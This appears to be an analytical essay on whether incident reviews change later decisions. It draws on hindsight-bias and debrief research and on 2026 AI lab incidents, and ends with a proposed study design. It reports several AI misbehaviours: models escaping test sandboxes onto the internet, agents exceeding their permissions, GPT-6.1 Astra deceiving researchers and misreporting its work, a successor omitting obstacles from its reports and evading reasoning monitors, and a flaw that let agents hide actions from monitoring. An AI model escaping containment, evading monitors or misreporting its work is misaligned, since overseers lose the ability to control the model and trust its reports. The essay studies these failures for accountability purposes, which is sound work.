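The holiday study suggests that having decisions reviewed by people who didn't make them could reduce self-justification, because people didn't come to prefer a place that a computer had picked for them. A study of 39 students choosing holidays is weak evidence for reorganising a company, but the change is easy to make. Separate reviewers can still be biased by outcomes. Baron and Hershey's students had no connection to the doctors they judged, but they were still harsher when the patient died.

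**Records made at the time** protect against false memories better than against reinterpretation. Fischhoff's students all read the same description of the war, but the ending they were given changed how important they thought each sentence was. So a record of a warning should also include how seriously people took it and why. Staff may respond by writing records that make them look careful, which is one reason to keep the original messages too.

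Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone might have got lost on the way in. The sensible remedy is to make reviewers write down how events could have turned out differently before they give a verdict. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* says only that helping people reconstruct past perspectives "might help".

Each reviewer should argue against the conclusion they are inclined to reach. Outsiders reviewing an incident should explain why the decision could have seemed reasonable. If a company gives everyone that task, it will get excuses, so the managers who approved the decision should instead make the best case that they were careless. Anyone reviewing a release that caused no incident should also argue that the decision was careless.

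Under **process accountability**, the company tells people before they decide that reviewers will judge how they reached the decision, whatever the outcome. This should reduce the need to rationalise, because someone who decided carefully need not fear an unlucky result. The experiments above provide only indirect evidence on this, since they tested people who were judging rather than people who expected to be judged.

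They do suggest that the promise will be hard to keep. Executives may sincerely believe in judging the process and still punish people who were unlucky, as Aiyer and colleagues' volunteers did on a small scale. The promise is more credible if reviewers judge the process before they learn the outcome. Staff may also concentrate on looking thorough, by holding long meetings and getting every box signed. Reviewers can discourage this by asking what evidence would have changed the decision.

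### Repeating the exercise

Reviews may become less effective as people get used to them. Klein, who knows the premortem method well, has warned that it is being misused, but we can't tell from his warning how quickly an exercise loses its effect or whether repetition is the cause.

In Baron and Hershey's experiment, students gave equal scores to 46% of the matched pairs, partly because they remembered and repeated their earlier answers. This made their scores more consistent and probably reduced outcome bias, but a reviewer who copies an earlier answer also repeats its mistakes. The students saw all 15 cases in one sitting, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over a series of quarterly reviews.

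Practice could also make people better at reviewing, particularly if they learn which of their criticisms were right. A company could test this by occasionally giving reviewers an old decision record with a known weakness, such as an objection that nobody answered. If reviewers find these weaknesses less often after a year, the reviews have become routine. The company could then change the reviewers or the questions and test again.

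## Whether reviews change later decisions

A company can review a release fairly without the review changing its next decision. Similarly, the game teams in the premortem study listed their projects' faults and carried on. Researchers have most often measured the effect of reviews by studying debriefs, in which people go over something they have just done and plan how to do it better. The US Army has used debriefs for decades and calls them after-action reviews.

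### Measured effects in other fields

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants, counting each team as one participant. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 when three samples with very large effects were excluded. The average improvement was smaller when researchers used objective measures such as simulator scores (0.58) than when someone rated the performance (1.07).

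Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also describe the average effect as an improvement of about 25%. Their percentages match a conversion from standard deviations into percentile ranks. An effect of 0.67 standard deviations would put a typical debriefed team ahead of about 75% of the teams without debriefs, or 25 percentile points above the middle, but it doesn't mean that debriefed teams made a quarter fewer mistakes.

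Many of the studies didn't assign people to groups at random, and 29 of the 46 samples only compared the same people before and after, so practice could explain some of the improvement. But the 17 samples with a separate control group had a slightly larger average effect (0.72), so practice is unlikely to explain all of it. Debriefs with a facilitator had a much larger effect than those without (0.75 against 0.25), although the lower figure comes from only two small samples.

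A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) covered 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average effect of 0.79. It counted several kinds of training result, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's earlier meta-analysis counted only performance. Keiser and Arthur found that objective records of the performance made debriefs more effective, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no benefit from aids such as video.

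Hospitals hold a more formal kind of review, called root cause analysis, after a patient is harmed. Safety staff often sort the resulting actions by strength. Suppose a nurse means to inject salt water but injects concentrated potassium, which can stop the heart, because the two bottles looked similar and stood side by side. Retraining the nurses is a weak action because it relies on people remembering. Taking concentrated potassium off the ward is a strong one, since it works even when everyone is tired. If all the actions on its list were weak, a hospital could carry out every one and still be nearly as dangerous as before.

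Transport safety boards track whether recipients follow their recommendations. America's NTSB has long reported that recipients handle roughly four in five acceptably. That is impressive for an agency that can't compel anyone to act, but the board itself decides what is acceptable, and some recommendations take years. The figure also doesn't measure whether the recommended changes prevented accidents.

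### Why debriefs are a poor guide to releases

The debrief studies are encouraging, but they mostly cover people practising a task. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples involved simulations. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes. A surgical team practising in a simulator can discuss its mistakes and try again the same afternoon. An AI company may wait months for its next comparable release, which will involve a different model and perhaps different managers. If nothing goes wrong, the company still won't know whether it made a better decision or was lucky.

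People in debriefs also had less to fear than OpenAI's staff, who were explaining a break-in that could lead to a lawsuit against the company. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a discussion as a debrief only if it was meant to help people improve, not to punish or judge them.

Serious incidents are too rare for anyone to measure the effect on releases in the same way. If reviews halved the chance of a serious incident from 10% per release to 5%, researchers would need about 435 releases with reviews and 435 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They could more realistically follow individual findings and see what the company did about them.

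### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

The table follows the main findings from 2026 to the latest published evidence, most of it from November.

| Finding | Promised change | Action taken | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 23–30 July:** hacking tests relied on one layer of protection, which someone had set up wrongly | Several layers, including live monitoring | Paused partners' tests and, briefly, its own. Both had resumed by 31 August | Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. METR's findings aren't out |
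| **Anthropic, 31 August:** some flawed training tasks had got past its checks | Stricter rules for dismissing a warning about a task | Paused higher-risk tasks for several weeks. Most training had resumed by 31 August | No outside check published |
| **Anthropic, 9 September:** tests before release gave no warning of the models' behaviour | Tests aimed at that behaviour | Added them | Newer models did serious harm less often in simulations |
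| **OpenAI, 26 August:** hacking tests had weak isolation and no monitoring of models' reasoning | Better isolation, and monitoring whenever its strongest models train or take tests with tools | Paused some training in August. Restarted its largest run on 28 August | A model in training got online on 20 September. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes |
| **OpenAI, 26 August:** early warnings hadn't reached the right people | The 30-minute rule, and clear authority to stop a run | Automatic alerts that page staff | California alleges that the run of 20 September continued for two hours after detection |
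| **OpenAI, 20 September:** a configuration error had let the model online | Stronger defences before training resumed | Second pause. Resumed on 1 October with internet access barred | OpenAI's own agents found more flaws during the pause, which it says it fixed |
| **OpenAI, late September:** GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stay within its permissions well enough | Stronger safeguards | Shelved the model. Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but reported obstacles less fully |
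| **OpenAI, September and October:** searches of past activity found more incidents | A regular process for reporting them | Published six reports in September and four in October | California says that OpenAI has made 27 incidents public and told investigators of more than 80 |

Both companies plainly did something after their reviews. It is harder to tell whether they would have done it anyway.

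### Which changes came from the reviews?

Anthropic's halt to its hacking tests has the clearest cause. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search old transcripts, and what it found led staff to stop the tests on 23 July. At that point, no victim had complained, no regulator had asked and the public knew nothing.

The safeguards that followed had more possible causes, because the incidents were public by then. Some were strong in the hospital sense, such as Anthropic's monitor, which blocks an attempt to leave a test before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Others relied on people or models following instructions. For instance, outside testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. The change is sensible because the old wording was false, but it doesn't remove the need to close the connection.

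Anthropic had also begun improving its training before the incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If this account is accurate, the company can make expensive changes without a public scandal to prompt them. However, Anthropic published the account after the incidents, when it had a reason to show that it had already been careful.

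The earlier work makes the third row harder to interpret. Anthropic suspects that updated training tasks made its newer models less prone to biased reasoning, so some of that improvement may have started in April, independently of the July review. The review's distinctive contribution was finding that the spring effort had overlooked tests, especially those that partners ran.

OpenAI's August pause is more ambiguous. On 18 August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* post. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards both because of the Hugging Face incident and because of the coming Astra model's capabilities. It had announced on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, so it might have paused some training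 even without the incident.

Public pressure probably did more to get the review published than to stop the training. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president had dodged journalists' questions the day before. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI named METR and Redwood Research as outside assessors. The demands on OpenAI were mainly for disclosure, whereas a training pause is expensive and hard for outsiders to check.

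A new incident caused the second pause. After the model got online on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it repaired before resuming on 1 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Barring internet access was a stronger action than most of those in August, but OpenAI took it only after the second incident.

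Outside reviews may also have led to some repairs. METR and Redwood said on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the patches, The Straits Times reported.

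### The shelved model and its successor

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the company's own tests, not a review of a past decision. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or telling users about the work it had done.

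The Hugging Face break-in in July may still have influenced the decision, since its main lesson was about agents exceeding their task. But customers don't want an assistant that opens their files without permission and misreports what it did, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI made the decision days after the September incident, while California was investigating. Nothing public shows how much each reason influenced it.

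The successor to GPT-6.1 makes OpenAI's decision to shelve that model look less impressive. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and just before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison.

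The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. This monitoring was OpenAI's main response to the July incident, and it could provide less protection with each new model even if the company keeps its promise.

OpenAI did add a stronger protection before extending its staff's use of the new model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it built a central system called Control Room, which watches models' tasks and can stop them. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI trained this later security model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and based its safety test for the launch partly on the July break-in. Of all the changes, this test most directly links a past incident to a later release decision. Like the replay of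 July's activity, however, it draws on an incident that OpenAI had already studied.

### Disclosure and the California lawsuit

OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company rated two of them critical but didn't find or disclose those two until months after they happened. OpenAI had been searching its models' past activity since July and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Those notices probably came from its review, because most of the organisations couldn't have asked about events they didn't know of.

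State investigators apparently learned more than the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its complaint says the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to withhold some cases, such as protecting a victim whose systems were still vulnerable. But the gap between 27 and 80 suggests that legal pressure led OpenAI to disclose information it hadn't yet published through its own reporting process.

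OpenAI denies that it has systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, the company said that it had investigated the Hugging Face incident in detail and added a round-the-clock response team, and that every large developer faces similar risks.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will make it harder to tell why the company makes later changes. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). If OpenAI improves its tests in 2027, it may be acting on its August review, obeying an order or trying to avoid one.

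### Did OpenAI's first review fail?

The incident on 20 September came 25 days after OpenAI published its review and 23 days after it restarted its largest training run. A model again got online through a route that staff thought they had closed. In August, OpenAI had described new controls meant to keep a single breach from giving a model unauthorised internet access, but in September one configuration error was enough to give a model that access.

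The restart is also uncomfortably similar to the one on 7 July. Both times, OpenAI repaired the faults it knew about and resumed risky work, and a model soon found another way out. In August, the company said that some research was resuming while other work needed further upgrades. It could presumably have barred internet access altogether then too, and reviewers who had taken the July restart seriously should at least have considered it.

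OpenAI said that a person began looking at the September alert within minutes. California doesn't dispute this but alleges that the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. If OpenAI classed the alert as one of its most severe, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false. If it didn't, the company should explain why a model escaping during training wasn't severe enough. In August, OpenAI had described automatic shutdown only as a goal, so it didn't break a promise by failing to stop the run automatically.

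However, the second incident was much smaller. The model reached an outside chatbot, and nothing published suggests that it broke into another company. OpenAI's monitor detected it within minutes, whereas in the summer staff stopped the tests almost eight weeks after the first sighting of unauthorised internet access. Better monitoring will also reveal escapes that a company would previously have missed, so the number it records can rise even as it becomes safer.

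One repeat is weak evidence about whether a review worked. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such escapes used to happen at random about once a month, and that the review either halved the rate or did nothing. The chance of at least one escape in 25 days would be 34% if the rate had halved and 57% if it hadn't changed. After a repeat in that period, someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower their confidence that the review worked from 50% to about 38%.

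The review seems to have improved detection but not to have done enough to prevent escapes. Whether it also improved the human response depends on what happened in those two hours. OpenAI could settle that by publishing when it paged staff, how it classified the alert and when somebody stopped the run.

### A study that could settle it

Most of this uncertainty comes from trying to reconstruct causes afterwards. Researchers could avoid much of it by registering promises in advance, as medical researchers register trials.

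Within 30 days of finishing a review, a developer would register each promised change with an independent body, listing its owner, its deadline, and the evidence that would show it was complete. The developer would also list improvements it had already planned before the incident, so that it couldn't credit them to the review later. Two outside raters would grade each promise as weak or strong before anyone knew whether the developer had kept it.

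At 6 and 12 months, checkers would examine the safeguards themselves, because a manager's assurance isn't enough. If a company had promised to stop runaway tests within 30 minutes, the checkers would stage an escape without warning the staff and time the response. They would mark each promise as kept, partly kept, replaced or dropped, and record any reason. The second check matters because a safeguard that works at six months may disappear once the staff who built it move to other projects.

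The terms checkers work under would matter as much as their skill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but a study shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can trust checkers more when the checkers are free to disagree in public.

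OpenAI's new pilot programme could provide some of the access this study needs. Under the programme, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce are due to examine experimental models, training data, code and monitoring systems. However, Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material. The study's checkers would need to choose for themselves which promises to test.

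**Comparison across developers.** Developers see the same headlines and face many of the same regulators, so comparing those that have just reviewed an incident of their own with those that haven't can help isolate the effect of reviews. Suppose the reviewing companies had 40% of the safeguards on a list before their reviews and 80% a year later, while the others went from 40% to 65%. Publicity, regulation and general progress could explain 25 points of the increase, leaving about 15 for the reviews. With perhaps half a dozen companies, this would be suggestive at best. Companies that have incidents may also differ from the rest in other ways, and a company can learn from a competitor's published review, which would make the effect of reviews look too small.

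A comparison within companies would give stronger evidence. OpenAI has apparently had more than 80 incidents in one year, and near misses would add more cases. Researchers could give every serious incident a full review and randomly assign minor ones to either a full review or a one-page note. A year later, people who didn't know which minor incidents had received full reviews would check whether the same cause had led to another event. If causes recurred after 45% of the notes and 15% of the full reviews, a study with about 36 cases in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is far more practical than waiting for 870 releases, though a result for minor incidents might not apply to decisions about a whole model.

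Companies could respond to such a study by promising less. A developer that registered one easy change and made it would get a perfect score, so the checkers should also count findings for which the company promised no change. Executives may object that publishing a list of unfinished repairs would help attackers and plaintiffs. Each promise could stay private until its deadline passed, with the number of promises public from the start so that nobody could quietly remove one.
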